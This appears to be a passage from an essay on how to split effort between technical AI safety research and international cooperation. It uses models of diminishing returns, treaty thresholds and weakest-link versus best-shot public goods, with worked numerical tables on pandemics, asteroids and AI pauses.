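In this model, R is all the effort so far, not this year's budget. The difference matters when two fields have grown at different speeds. By McAleese's counts, technical AI safety work doubled between 2022 and 2025, while non-technical work grew fivefold. If both had always grown at those rates, the technical field would have accumulated about 2,900 person-years of work and the non-technical field about 1,200. That is a ratio of 2.4 to 1, compared with 1.2 to 1 for the number of people working in each field today. Most of the non-technical group don't work on cooperation, but if work on cooperation has grown as fast as the group, current headcounts overstate how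 much has gone into it relative to technical work.

For problems that others will eventually solve anyway, Cotton-Barratt uses annual spending, because an extra dollar then mainly brings the solution forward. For fusion, he assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Under these assumptions, each extra dollar returns about $22.

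Existential risks complicate this because a solution has to arrive before the catastrophe. If only total effort by that deadline matters, R should include all the money that other people will spend before then, so a fast-growing field is already more crowded than it looks. An early dollar may still be worth more than a late one. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models how an AI company should divide its computing power and favours doing safety work early, since knowledge gained early lowers the danger at every later stage. An early agreement would have the same advantage if it lasted.

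### Many problems in one field

Real fields contain many problems, and Cotton-Barratt expects such fields to follow a "law of logarithmic returns", a law only in the loose sense that Moore's law is. He assumes that the problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and that harder problems aren't systematically more valuable.

A field might face ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million. If it starts with the easiest, it solves the first ten for $10 million, the next ten for another $100 million and the last ten for another $1 billion. Each batch brings roughly the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before. This example involves no uncertainty, so the field's actual results would show logarithmic returns in hindsight.

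In his own example, a field has 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of work and each of the others is 1.05 times as hard as the last, so the hardest takes about 125. Solving them all takes about 2,600 units. (Cotton-Barratt gives 2,484, which leaves out the last problem.) The number that people solve along the way depends on whether they can tell which problems are easy:

| Units of work so far | Solved, taking the easiest first | Solved, working on all at once |
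|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 58 |
| 2,000 | 94 | 81 |

If returns are logarithmic, the next unit of work is a fifth as valuable after 1,000 units as after 200, and half as valuable after 2,000 as after 1,000. If a field takes the easiest problems first, the declines are similar, by factors of 4.6 and 2. If it works on all its problems at once, Cotton-Barratt finds that the value falls by a factor of about 4 and then only 1.4, because fewer problems remain and the field concentrates its effort on them. With 200 problems instead of 100, the second factor is 1.9. He doubts that the slower decline is realistic, since in most fields more work raises more questions.

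He also assumes that no single problem in the field is worth far more than the rest. That could easily be false for cooperation on AI if most of the benefit would come from one agreement between the United States and China.

### Evidence from science and industry

If returns are logarithmic, a field whose resources grow exponentially will produce results at a steady rate. Cotton-Barratt points out that the US has approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate while spending on drug research grew exponentially. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries follow the same pattern.

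Another case is the experience curve, in which the unit cost of a good tends to fall by a fixed percentage each time its total production doubles. This fits the law if producers put effort into learning in proportion to what they make, and if separate improvements multiply, so that two ideas that each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter.

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's law on 19th-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total workforce. The data fitted the law except in the early phases of each discipline, when results grew more like the square root of effort. The data also fluctuated a lot around the trend. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting first-rate contributors measures progress well.

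I would put limited weight on these cases.

The steady pace of drug approvals could also be due to regulators demanding larger trials, and none of the data cover diplomacy or lobbying. The data support diminishing returns in general more strongly than a specifically logarithmic relationship.

Cotton-Barratt also expects returns to be higher than logarithmic early in a field and lower near its end. AI alignment and AI cooperation are both young fields, so their returns may be falling more slowly than the usual assumption implies.

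### The exponent η

A more general formula allows for different rates:

marginal value = c × R^(−η)

The exponent η (the Greek letter eta) measures how fast returns fall, and c sets how productive the field is at a given size. If η is 0, returns never fall. If it is 1, they are logarithmic. The square-root pattern of young disciplines corresponds to 0.5. (*Against neglectedness* used D for what is here 1 − η.)

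Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used an η of 0.375 for GiveWell's recommended charities, according to *Technical updates to our global health and wellbeing cause prioritization framework* (Favaloro and Berger, 2021). With that η, doubling the charities' expected funding would lower the value of the next dollar by 23%.

| η | Fall in marginal value when a field doubles | Times lower in a field 6 times larger | 10 times larger | 20 times larger |
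|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 23% | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 50% | 6 | 10 | 20 |

If cooperation and technical research differed only in headcount, the next person would be 6 to 20 times as valuable in cooperation at η = 1, but only two or three times as valuable at η = 0.375.

Open Philanthropy expected GiveWell's charities to have an unusually low η because they deliver goods that are easy to buy in larger quantities. Research and advocacy depend more on people, so Open Philanthropy started by assuming that returns to both are closer to logarithmic. This is a guess about broad categories, and because it treats research and advocacy alike, it doesn't support Ohl's view that cooperation runs into diminishing returns sooner than technical research.

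The exponent also affects the best split of a budget, which Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization*, describes Open Philanthropy seeking in its global health work. If two fields have the same η and neither changes the value of the other, the next dollar does equal good in both when

R₁/R₂ = (c₁/c₂)^(1/η)

Suppose technical research is twice as productive as cooperation when the two fields are the same size. The best split is then 2 to 1 in favor of technical research if η is 1, 4 to 1 if it is 0.5, and a little over 6 to 1 if it is 0.375. So the present division of people could be about right if η is low, even with only a modest advantage for technical research, but badly wrong if returns are logarithmic (η = 1). Ohl's question about the best ratio can't be usefully answered until someone narrows down η.

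Returns can also fall for two different reasons, which a single exponent hides. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a formula for technological progress in the whole economy that separates them:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. Doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 68%, since they get in each other's way or duplicate work. With the same number of researchers, doubling the level of technology cuts its growth rate to about a fifth, because researchers have already made the easier discoveries.

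Crowding may be the bigger problem for cooperation, because many groups want meetings with the same few officials. A funder can relieve crowding by spreading the same money over more years, although waiting doesn't bring back easy discoveries. An election in that time may also bring in officials who haven't heard the arguments. But if a catastrophe could come within a few years, a funder may not have time to spread out its spending.

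### Why the exponent differs between fields

The exponent η depends on how many opportunities are only slightly worse than the best ones. Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on projects that each do at least 100 units of good per million dollars. If it lowers its standard to 50 units, it can spend $20 million in total with η = 1, or about $63 million with η = 0.375. In general, halving the standard multiplies the available spending by 2^(1/η), provided the funder takes the best projects first and η is the same at every standard.

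Bednet charities have a low η because there is nearly always another district where nets would do almost as much good. Lobbying for one US–China agreement may be at the other extreme. If accepting projects half as cost-effective made room for only 40% more spending, η would be about 2, and an extra dollar would do about a hundredth as much good in a field ten times larger.

A broad field usually has a lower exponent than the narrow ones inside it, because funders can move money to a new approach when the old one gets crowded. Cooperation work includes DNA screening rules, incident reporting and inspection methods as well as lobbying for treaties. Ohl's concession may therefore hold for treaty lobbying but not for cooperation as a whole.

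The formula can't hold all the way down to zero spending, since the first dollar would then have infinite value. It is only meant for comparing fields that already exist.

### How much tractability can vary

If returns are logarithmic, most problems worth considering arguably lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. Suppose that doubling the resources for a typical problem solves 10% of it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to solve the same 10%. Most problems that people can solve at all are easier than that. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, and few important problems that easy remain unsolved.

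Cotton-Barratt gets a similar result by splitting tractability into parts:

tractability = p × θ / ln(y/R)

Here p is the chance that the problem is solvable within the highest plausible total, y, and θ adjusts for whether success is plausible near present spending. The rest of the formula varies little because it is logarithmic. By this measure, a problem that might take a million times the effort so far is still a sixth as tractable as one that might take ten times.

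But p and θ can be close to zero, and people disagree about whether they are. MIRI thinks alignment researchers have almost no chance of succeeding in time. McGuire thinks the current US–China relationship may not allow much more than the two governments have already agreed. Either could be right, in which case the hundredfold range would not apply to that work. Even within the range, a difference in tractability could easily outweigh a gap of 6 to 20 times in headcount. The argument is a good reason to doubt someone who casually calls one problem a thousand times less tractable than another, but we can't use it to rank cooperation against technical research.

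### Treaties and thresholds

Cotton-Barratt says the logarithmic law should apply to lobbying for a range of related policy changes. Much cooperation work fits that description. Persuading one more country to require DNA screening does some good by itself, and so does getting two governments to agree on what counts as a serious AI incident. Some of these tasks are also much harder than others, which is a condition for the law to apply.

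A comprehensive AI treaty may be different. A campaign for one could achieve almost nothing for years, succeed quickly once enough politicians support it, and then have little left to do. As spending increased, the chance of success would barely change at first, then rise steeply, then level off.

For example, suppose the chance of success is

1 / (1 + (T/R)^4)

where R is total spending and T is the amount that gives even odds. The middle column of the table shows the chance when T is known to be $500 million. The last column is for a funder who thinks T is equally likely to be $125 million, $250 million, $500 million, $1 billion or $2 billion.

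| Total spending | Chance of success, T known | Chance of success, T uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.2% | 6% |
| $200 million | 2.5% | 24% |
| $400 million | 29% | 44% |
| $800 million | 87% | 63% |
| $1.6 billion | 99% | 83% |

With a known threshold, each extra million dollars adds about 0.02 percentage points when funding is between $100 million and $200 million, and 0.14 points when it is between $400 million and $800 million. Returns rise before they fall, so in this range an extra million adds more to a better-funded campaign than to a neglected one.

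Uncertainty about where the threshold is removes most of this effect. In the last column, each doubling adds between 17 and 20 points, which is very close to logarithmic returns. The funder might be near a low threshold or far from a high one, and averaging over these possibilities turns several steep curves into one gradual one. So to reject the logarithmic assumption, a critic has to know roughly where the threshold is, not just that it exists.

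Cotton-Barratt accepts that the assumption of logarithmic returns fails when a project has a large, predictable minimum cost. When COVID-19 appeared, for example, raising total spending on a vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have made almost no difference to the chance of success, because delivering doses to billions of people was bound to cost far more. An AI treaty has costs like this too, including inspectors and years of meetings, but governments would pay most of them. An outside campaign's own minimum might be quite small.

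When a treaty needs a set number of ratifications, campaigners know the legal threshold but not what it would cost to win over the last few countries. A funder who learns that a campaign is two countries short should estimate the cost of winning over those two instead of relying on the smooth average of returns.

Technical research has thresholds as well. *Are there scale economies in scientific production?* (2014) used survey data from German research groups in three fields and found increasing returns over some range of sizes, which suggests that some of the groups were too small. A new alignment team might achieve little until it has enough engineers and computing power to run serious experiments. S-shaped returns are therefore a problem for research as well as cooperation, though a failed treaty campaign may leave less behind than a failed research project, where researchers can at least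 publish what didn't work.

### Telling the curves apart

The recent growth of AI safety offers one test. If a field's total effort multiplies over three years, each curve predicts a different change in how much it achieves per year:

| Returns | Effort doubles | Effort grows fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | No change | No change |
| η = 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 2.2 times as much |
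| η = 0.375 | 1.5 times as much | 2.7 times as much |
| Early part of an S-curve | More than 2 times | More than 5 times |

For technical research, a panel of experts could rate papers from 2022 and 2025 without knowing their dates. Another measure is the number of safety methods that AI companies adopt each year. Both would miss work whose value becomes clear only later, but they would distinguish constant output from output that more than doubled.

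The returns to cooperation are harder to measure than the returns to medical research. Medical researchers can compare their spending with healthy life expectancy, but a treaty's value depends on the catastrophes it prevents, which nobody observes. Elections and incidents also affect what governments sign, so a handful of AI agreements would be weak evidence about the effect of advocacy.

Smaller campaigns would provide more cases. Suppose advocates tried to get DNA screening laws passed in forty countries, and recorded what they spent in each and whether the law passed. If returns were logarithmic, each doubling of spending would raise the success rate by a similar amount. If there were a common threshold, nearly every campaign that spent less than that would fail and most that spent more would succeed. Advocates tend to spend more where they expect to win, which would distort the results,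 so they would need to vary some budgets at random. Even then, the results might not apply to an AI treaty, where the two main governments have much more at stake.

Grantmakers could get a rough estimate of η much sooner from applications they have already scored. They would take the amount they could spend on projects at least half as good as the weakest one they funded, and divide it by the amount they could spend at their current standard. A ratio of 2 implies an η of 1, while a ratio of about 6 implies 0.375. A clearly lower ratio for cooperation proposals than for technical ones would support Ohl's view that cooperation runs out of good opportunities sooner. The scores would have to be on a common scale, and a shortage of cooperation proposals might only mean that few people thought it was worth applying.

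## How countries' separate efforts combine

Formulas for diminishing returns treat all effort in a field as a single pool. But when a risk crosses borders, it can also matter which country makes the effort. If NASA could already deflect an asteroid, a second country that built a slightly worse system would add very little. If polio survived in only one country, a better vaccination campaign there would do more for the world than another campaign anywhere else.

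Economists use aggregator functions to describe how countries' contributions combine. They traditionally assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the overall level, as when each member of a community holds one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, the largest contribution sets it, as when anyone's effort might win a single, overwhelmingly important prize.

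Ohl's case for cooperation rests largely on the weakest-link rule.

### Seven rules and their incentives

Sandler's *Global Public Goods* (2023), a set of lecture slides for the United Nations, lists these rules and several others. Most of the examples in the table are his.

| Rule | What sets the level | Incentive for each country | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | The total of all contributions | Let others pay, since their contributions work as well as yours | Limiting greenhouse gases |
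| Weighted sum | The total, with some countries counting for more | Act if your own contribution has a large effect | Containing an Ebola outbreak |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | Match the lowest contributor and go no higher | Keeping a global network working |
| Weaker link | All contributions, with small ones counting for more | Stay fairly close to the others | Keeping a crop pest from spreading |
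| Threshold | Nothing until the total passes a set amount | Pay only if you expect the total to get there | A tsunami warning system |
| Better shot | All contributions, with large ones counting for more | Leave most of the work to the leaders | Several laboratories looking for a vaccine |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | Leave it to one capable country | Diverting a comet |

Under summation, when one country contributes more, the others have a reason to contribute less. Sandler notes that a small coalition may not benefit even its own members for this reason. In Ohl's pollution example, four countries gained by stopping together, but the other 189 were already polluting and could not pollute more. In practice, if four countries burned less oil and the price fell, other countries might burn more and cancel part of the gain.

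Free riding is much harder under the weakest-link rule, because a country that cuts its own contribution also lowers the level it enjoys. Hirshleifer concluded that weakest-link goods are underprovided considerably less than goods that follow the summation rule. He used this to explain why people are unusually unselfish in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. The same reasoning somewhat supports the hope that frightened governments would cooperate, provided they all believed that their survival might depend on each government doing its part.

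Countries may still disagree about how much to spend. Suppose Country A would spend up to 4 units on a weakest-link good however much others spent, and Country B would spend up to 7. Spending above 4 won't last, since A won't go higher and B gains nothing by going higher alone. In a correction to his paper, Hirshleifer (1985) showed that the best level for the two countries together lies between their two limits, if each further unit costs more than the last. Identical countries have the same limit, which is also the best level for them together. But in the example, any matching level below 4 is stable too. If each country expects the other to spend 2, neither has a reason to spend 3.

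With a best-shot good, one country pays and counts only its own benefit. Suppose an asteroid deflection system costs $20 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world. A country that gets a quarter of the benefit gains $25 billion, so it will build the system even if nobody helps. If the system were worth $60 billion to the world, the same country would gain only $15 billion and wouldn't build it. No smaller country would either, so the world would go without a system worth three times its cost.

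Hirshleifer found that underprovision is worse for best-shot goods than under summation. Sandler is more hopeful about best-shot goods when countries are unequal, since a rich country may be willing to pay for everybody. He expects weakest-link goods to do best when countries have similar incomes and tastes. Because the world has one or two very rich countries and many poor ones, best-shot goods may be easier to provide than weakest-link goods.

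Having several capable countries can also make coordination harder. *Heterogeneity, Coordination and the Provision of Best-Shot Public Goods* (Cherry, Cotten and Kroll, 2013) describes how several contributors may duplicate the work, or each may leave it to another. Both failures are worse when the contributors are identical, because none of them is the obvious one to act.

Sandler's list also includes joint products, where a contribution gives the contributor some private benefit as well as the shared one. This weakens the temptation to free ride. Alignment research that also makes a company's chatbot more useful is a joint product, so the company has reason to pay for it even if it ignores the benefit to everyone else.

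### Three countries and one formula

A single formula covers all the rules in the table except the threshold:

Q = (Σ wᵢ qᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Q is the level everyone enjoys, qᵢ is the contribution of country i, and wᵢ is its weight. The exponent ρ (the Greek letter rho) measures how well one country's contribution substitutes for another's:

- If ρ is 1, the formula gives a weighted sum, or plain summation when every weight is 1.
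- If ρ is below 1, it gives a weaker-link good, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity, Q approaches the smallest contribution.
- If ρ is above 1, it gives a better-shot good, and as ρ rises towards infinity, Q approaches the largest contribution.

The effect of a small extra contribution by country i is

wᵢ(Q/qᵢ)^(1−ρ)

When ρ is below 1, extra effort by a country has more effect the less that country already contributes, and the reverse is true when ρ is above 1.

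Suppose countries A, B and C contribute 10, 5 and 1. The table shows what happens if one of them adds one more unit. The weaker-link row uses ρ = −1 and the better-shot row ρ = 2, both with equal weights of one third. The levels in different rows aren't comparable, so only comparisons between countries within a row are meaningful.

| Rule | Level now | A adds 1 | B adds 1 | C adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
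| Summation | 16 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Weaker link | 2.31 | +0.02 | +0.06 | +1.44 |
| Better shot | 6.48 | +0.52 | +0.28 | +0.08 |
| Best shot | 10 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

Under the weakest-link rule, only extra effort from C helps until C reaches 5. After that, B has to add effort too, so each further step takes two units instead of one. Under the best-shot rule, B would have to add more than 5 units to make any difference. One more unit from any of the three would deliver the whole benefit if the threshold were 17, but nothing if it were 30.

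The intermediate rules are probably more common than the extremes. Cornes and Hartley (2007) treat weaker-link and better-shot goods as the general cases, and Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot rules as the extremes. They also find that a weaker-link good has only one stable outcome, so countries can't get stuck at a low level of effort just because each expects the others to stay there.

Nobody has a good way to estimate ρ for a risk like AI. Hirshleifer's correction describes the cases between summation and weakest link in a way that may be easier to use. It ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives the smaller ones larger weights. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the three countries above would reach a level of

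(1 × 1) + (0.5 × 5) + (0.25 × 10) = 6

An expert on laboratory safety might be able to say whether improving safety in the second-worst country would help half as much as improving it in the worst, but would struggle to estimate ρ.

### Do people behave as the models predict?

In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the summation, weakest-link and best-shot rules in the laboratory. In the best-shot game, one player chose a contribution, and a second player saw it and then chose their own. The larger contribution determined the benefit to both players. David Levine gives the payoffs in *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, and the last column of the table here adds both players' gains when only one contributes.

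| Larger contribution | Benefit to each player | Net gain to a sole contributor | Gain to both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $1.64 | $1.95 | $0.31 | $2.26 |
| $3.28 | $3.70 | $0.42 | $4.12 |
| $4.10 | $4.50 | $0.40 | $4.90 |
| $6.50 | $6.60 | $0.10 | $6.70 |

A selfish second player who sees the first player contribute nothing does best by paying $3.28. If the first player has already paid something, the second never gains by paying more. The first player should foresee this and pay nothing, which earns $3.70 at no cost. According to Levine, this is roughly what happened.

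The example also shows why best-shot goods tend to be underprovided. The two players together would gain most if one contributed $6.50, but that player has no reason to contribute more than $3.28, so they end up with $4.12 between them instead of $6.70. If the same payoffs applied to a weakest-link game, both players would contribute $3.28, which would also be best for them as a pair.

Harrison and Hirshleifer found that the results closely matched the predictions under all three rules when players moved in turn. When players chose at the same time, without seeing each other's decisions, they made only partial progress towards the ideal. Governments that run secret programmes are closer to this second situation.

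The players in the original experiment didn't know each other's payoffs, though they took turns going first and could work out that the payoffs were the same. In 1992, Prasnikar and Roth kept each player in one role for ten games and told only some of them that their opponents had the same payoffs. When players knew this, the first mover never contributed in the last eight games. When they didn't, one player usually paid $3.28 and the other nothing, but in over half of these games the first mover paid. A country that hopes a rival will pay for the good therefore has to know how much the rival wants it.

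Larger groups do worse with weakest-link goods. Gillet and Van Vugt report that two-player experiments confirmed Hirshleifer's prediction of efficiency and three-player experiments went fairly well, but groups of more than three usually failed to coordinate. This may be because the chance that everyone does their part falls quickly as a group grows. If each country is 95% likely to do its part, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 86% with three countries and about 1 in 17,000 with 190. This is mildly encouraging for an agreement between the few countries that can build the most advanced AI, but discouraging for rules on DNA orders that every country has to enforce.

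### When one failure is enough

When a single failure anywhere would cause a catastrophe, every country's safety affects the total risk, so the common label "weakest-link problem" is not quite accurate. Suppose the chance of accidentally releasing a deadly virus each year is 0.1% for laboratories in one country, 0.2% in a second and 2% in a third. If the accidents are independent, the total risk is about 2.3%. Making the first two countries perfectly safe would lower it to 2%, while halving the risk in the third would lower it to 1.3%.

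The careless country deserves most of the attention because it has the most risk to remove. But cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth about the same in any of the three countries, and the careful countries' precautions still help when the careless one does nothing. Because the risks are small, the total risk is close to their sum, so summation describes this case much better than the weakest-link rule does.

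Now suppose a terrorist wants to buy the DNA to make that virus and can order from a supplier in any of the three countries. If the terrorist knows which supplier doesn't screen its orders, strict screening in the other two countries achieves nothing. This is a true weakest link, because the terrorist can choose the supplier. If the terrorist picked a supplier at random, screening in two countries would stop two thirds of attempts, and the countries' efforts would again add up.

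The difference matters for treaties that some countries don't sign. A laboratory safety agreement that covers 80% of the risk is worth having even if the remaining countries never join. A screening agreement with the same coverage might be worth far less, depending on how well informed attackers are. Ohl's claim that one careless country could undo everyone else's caution holds fully only for the second kind of agreement.

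### Classifying the risks

Ohl asked which aggregator fits each major risk. Most risks involve several tasks, and countries' efforts combine differently from task to task, so classifying the tasks makes more sense.

| Task | Closest rule | Whose effort matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Deflecting an asteroid | Best shot | The most capable space agency |
| Eradicating a disease | Weakest link | The last countries with cases |
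| Cutting greenhouse gases | Summation | Whoever can cut emissions most cheaply |
| Avoiding nuclear war | Weighted sum | The United States and Russia, then other nuclear states |
| Preventing laboratory accidents | Summation of separate risks | Countries with the most dangerous work and poorest safety |
| Screening DNA orders | Weakest or weaker link | The suppliers with the loosest checks |
| Inventing a vaccine | Better shot | The leading laboratories |
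| Delaying dangerous AI | Weakest link among capable countries | The United States and China for now |
| Discovering alignment methods | Better shot | The leading research groups |
| Containing an unsafe AI system | Disputed | Depends on whether defenders can stop it |

Asteroid defence is about as close to a pure best shot as any effort against existential risk. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. NASA needed no treaty to do this, and every country would benefit if it used the method on an asteroid heading for Earth. Some agreement would still be useful, because a deflection that fell short could move the point of impact from one country to another, and a country that can push asteroids away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. Preventing that misuse depends on the restraint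 of every country with the capability.

Countries' efforts combine differently in disease control than in eradication, even for the same disease. Each country that vaccinates against polio prevents some cases at home and some abroad, so control depends on a weighted sum of countries' efforts. Eradication would also let the world eventually stop vaccinating, but only after every country has eliminated the disease. Smallpox is the only human disease that has been eradicated. By 2025, wild polio was endemic only in Afghanistan and Pakistan, but all other countries had to keep vaccinating because of those two.

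A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so emissions fit summation well. Developing cheaper solar panels or batteries is closer to a better shot, since other countries can buy or copy the best design. This is one reason a country with 2% of emissions might still have a large effect on climate change.

Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) discusses goods that depend on a single best effort, on the weakest links, on everyone's combined effort or on mutual restraint, where countries have to refrain from doing something. The last category is useful for thinking about nuclear war. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a war could start between several pairs of them. These risks roughly add up, so India and Pakistan can make the world safer by improving their crisis communications even if the United States and Russia do nothing. But the United States and Russia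 matter much more, because they own nearly nine tenths of all warheads and a war between them would be far more likely to threaten civilisation.

### Pandemics and the universal countermeasure

People who think mainly about prevention will tend to see engineered pandemics as a problem that needs nearly every country, while those who think mainly about treatment will see a problem that one excellent laboratory could solve. If Ohl's imaginary instant-vaccine device existed, the second view would be right.

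Several laboratories searching for a vaccine are usually more likely to find one than a single laboratory is. If each has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two laboratories and 66% with three. A second country's programme therefore still helps, but adds less than the first. An agreement to share the work could prevent duplication.

An invention also has to reach people. A few countries developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year, yet by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Developing the vaccines was a best-shot or better-shot good, but protection depended on factories, freezers and clinics in each country. If an engineered virus spread in weeks, a countermeasure that took even three months to make and distribute could arrive too late for most of the world.

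Some defences, such as protective masks and air filters, avoid these problems because they work against almost any airborne virus and a government can buy them in advance. They mainly protect the country that stocks them, so governments have a stronger selfish reason to pay for them than for a global public good. They also limit the damage that a careless foreign laboratory can do. Governments can adopt them without a treaty or a perfect invention, though the poorest countries would still need help to pay for them.

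Early warning is another mixed case. Sandler lists disease surveillance as a weakest-link good, because an outbreak can spread unnoticed from a country that isn't monitoring for it. But airports can test wastewater from international flights, which may detect infections that began in such a country. As these systems improve, the world depends less on surveillance in the worst-prepared countries.

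So prevention is close to a weakest-link problem against a determined attacker, while response could in principle become a best-shot problem. The case for putting treaties first is strong as long as no countermeasure can arrive before a virus has spread. No such countermeasure exists today, and a donor who expects one in ten years still has to consider the risk until then.

### AI: the last careless developer or the first safe one

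The disagreement about AI is more fundamental because it concerns what a safe system could do to an unsafe one. If a single misaligned system could kill everyone whatever other systems existed, safety would depend on the most careless developer able to build one. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that the first safe system could stop anyone from building an unsafe one, in which case safety would depend on the most careful leading developer.

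The weakest-link view needs one correction, because a country that couldn't build a dangerous system for another decade can't set the level of safety today, however careless it is. To match Scher and colleagues' estimates of how much time a pause would gain, suppose that American companies could build a dangerous system in two years, Chinese companies in two and a half, and nobody else in less than four and a half.

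| Who pauses | First dangerous system arrives after |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 years |
| China alone | 2 years |
| The United States alone | 2.5 years |
| Both | 4.5 years |

China's pause gains the world nothing if China pauses alone, but it gains two years if the United States has already paused. Each country's pause is worth more when the other also pauses, so neither has much reason to go first. The table also suggests that a halt could begin with two governments, which would be much easier than the unanimous agreement that Yudkowsky called impossible. The halt would have to cover more countries as training became cheap enough for them.

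The same estimates are a problem for the best-shot view. If making a system safe takes an extra year and the closest rival is six months behind, the rival finishes first. The careful developer needs a larger lead or a faster way to make its system safe, and companies within one country may be less than six months apart. Even if a careful developer finished first, it would have to be able and willing to stop everyone else.

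AI companies also have different motives from the suppliers of an ordinary best-shot good. In Harrison and Hirshleifer's game, players held back because the contributor paid and the other player shared the benefit. AI companies don't hold back, because the first to build a very capable system expects profits, and perhaps power, that it won't have to share. Capable AI is therefore a joint product with a large private reward, while its safety is mostly a public good. The prediction that best-shot goods get too little effort may be right for safety, even as several companies put far more effort into the race to build capable AI than would be good for everyone.

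If AI improves gradually, the right rule could lie between the two extremes. Many systems of similar ability would exist at once, and safe ones might contain an unsafe one if they had much more computing power. The United States and China have roughly 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to figures in The Korea Times. Making AI safe in both countries would achieve most of what is needed under a weighted sum, but the remaining 10% could still be fatal under the weakest-link rule.

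Which of these is closest to the truth probably depends on the kind of attack. In computer security, a well-resourced defender with a better AI system might find and fix weaknesses before an attacker used them, though Scher and colleagues doubt that defenders would finish in time. With an engineered virus, a safe system with 99 times the attacker's computing power might still be unable to produce and deliver a treatment before billions of people were infected. People who expect attacks with engineered viruses should therefore put more weight on stopping every capable developer. Hoping that a strong and careful leader can protect others is more reasonable for attacks on computer systems.

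Alignment research fits both views. Finding a method is a better-shot problem because one discovery can be useful everywhere. Getting every dangerous developer to use it may be a weakest-link problem, unless the method is so cheap, or improves products so much, that nobody wants to skip it. One large market can also raise the lowest standard without a treaty, as the European Union's AI Act now does to some extent for companies that sell in the EU.

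### Aid, treaties and the cost of changing a country's effort

A weakest link may be a country that can't do better or one that doesn't want to. A poor country with no trained biosafety inspectors won't gain any by signing a treaty. Sandler recommends that global institutions, partnerships or a dominant country help such countries build capacity. Free screening software, training and equipment could do more for DNA security there than several years of negotiation.

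How contributions combine also affects whether transfers between countries help. Economists have shown that when contributions simply add up, moving income from one contributing country to another leaves the total unchanged, because the recipient contributes more and the donor less by the same amount. Under the weakest-link rule, money that helps the lowest contributor raises the level for everyone. A rich country may even benefit from giving the money with nothing else in return, since its own contribution above the minimum had no effect.

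But aid to a weakest link is also a public good. Its effect depends mostly on the total donated, and every rich country would like another to pay, so they are again tempted to free ride. A treaty among the donors might then be worth more than one that the recipient signs.

Best-shot goods can need agreements too, particularly when several countries could provide them. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) offers some theoretical support for institutions, finding that the right institutional structure leads to more cooperation for both weaker-link and better-shot goods. For weaker-link goods, it shows that countries can design self-enforcing arrangements that leave some of them better off and none worse off.

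None of this gives the cost of changing what a country does. In the weaker-link example with contributions of 10, 5 and 1, a small effort by C has 100 times the effect of the same effort by A. If C's government is hostile and it costs a funder 500 times as much to get that effort from C, the funder should work with A. What matters for a donor is

good done per dollar = effect of extra effort × extra effort per dollar

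(with the effect measured in the good it does), and the aggregator helps only with the first part. It also can't rank a treaty against a research programme, because it combines only one kind of contribution from different countries and has no common unit for comparing an inspector's visit with a laboratory result.

For AI, the larger obstacle may be what countries would give up by changing their effort. The United States and China already have the engineers and money to slow down or test their systems carefully, so capacity-building aid would do less to change their choices than it would for a laboratory that can't afford a working air filter. Each country would be more likely to want assurance that the other was also slowing down or testing carefully, and perhaps something in exchange.

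## How each kind of work changes the value of the other

A treaty can make a research programme more or less valuable. Suppose a risk stands at 10%, and a treaty and a new safety method would each halve it. On its own, the method cuts the risk by 5 percentage points. If the treaty is already in force, the method cuts the risk from 5% to 2.5%, or by only 2.5 points. The treaty and the method are then substitutes, meaning that each lowers the value of the other.

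DNA screening software and a rule that requires suppliers to use it are complements, because each is worth more when the other exists. A funder choosing between complements needs to know which is scarcer, whereas a funder choosing between close substitutes can back whichever does more per dollar and mostly ignore what others spend on the alternative.

### A formula for the best split

A simple way to model complements is to let C be the amount of cooperation work and T the amount of technical work, and to write the safety they produce together as

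S = C^α T^(1−α)

A 1% increase in cooperation work then raises safety by about α%. One more person on cooperation adds αS/C and one more on research adds (1−α)S/T, so the value of the first relative to the second is

(α/(1−α)) × (T/C)

Whether an extra person is worth more in cooperation or in technical research can depend entirely on who is counted as working on cooperation. As an illustration, suppose α = 0.3 and there are 600 technical researchers. If 60 people work on cooperation, one more of them is worth about 4.3 times as much as one more researcher. If the right count is 500, which includes nearly everyone in non-technical AI safety, one more is worth only about half as much as one more researcher.

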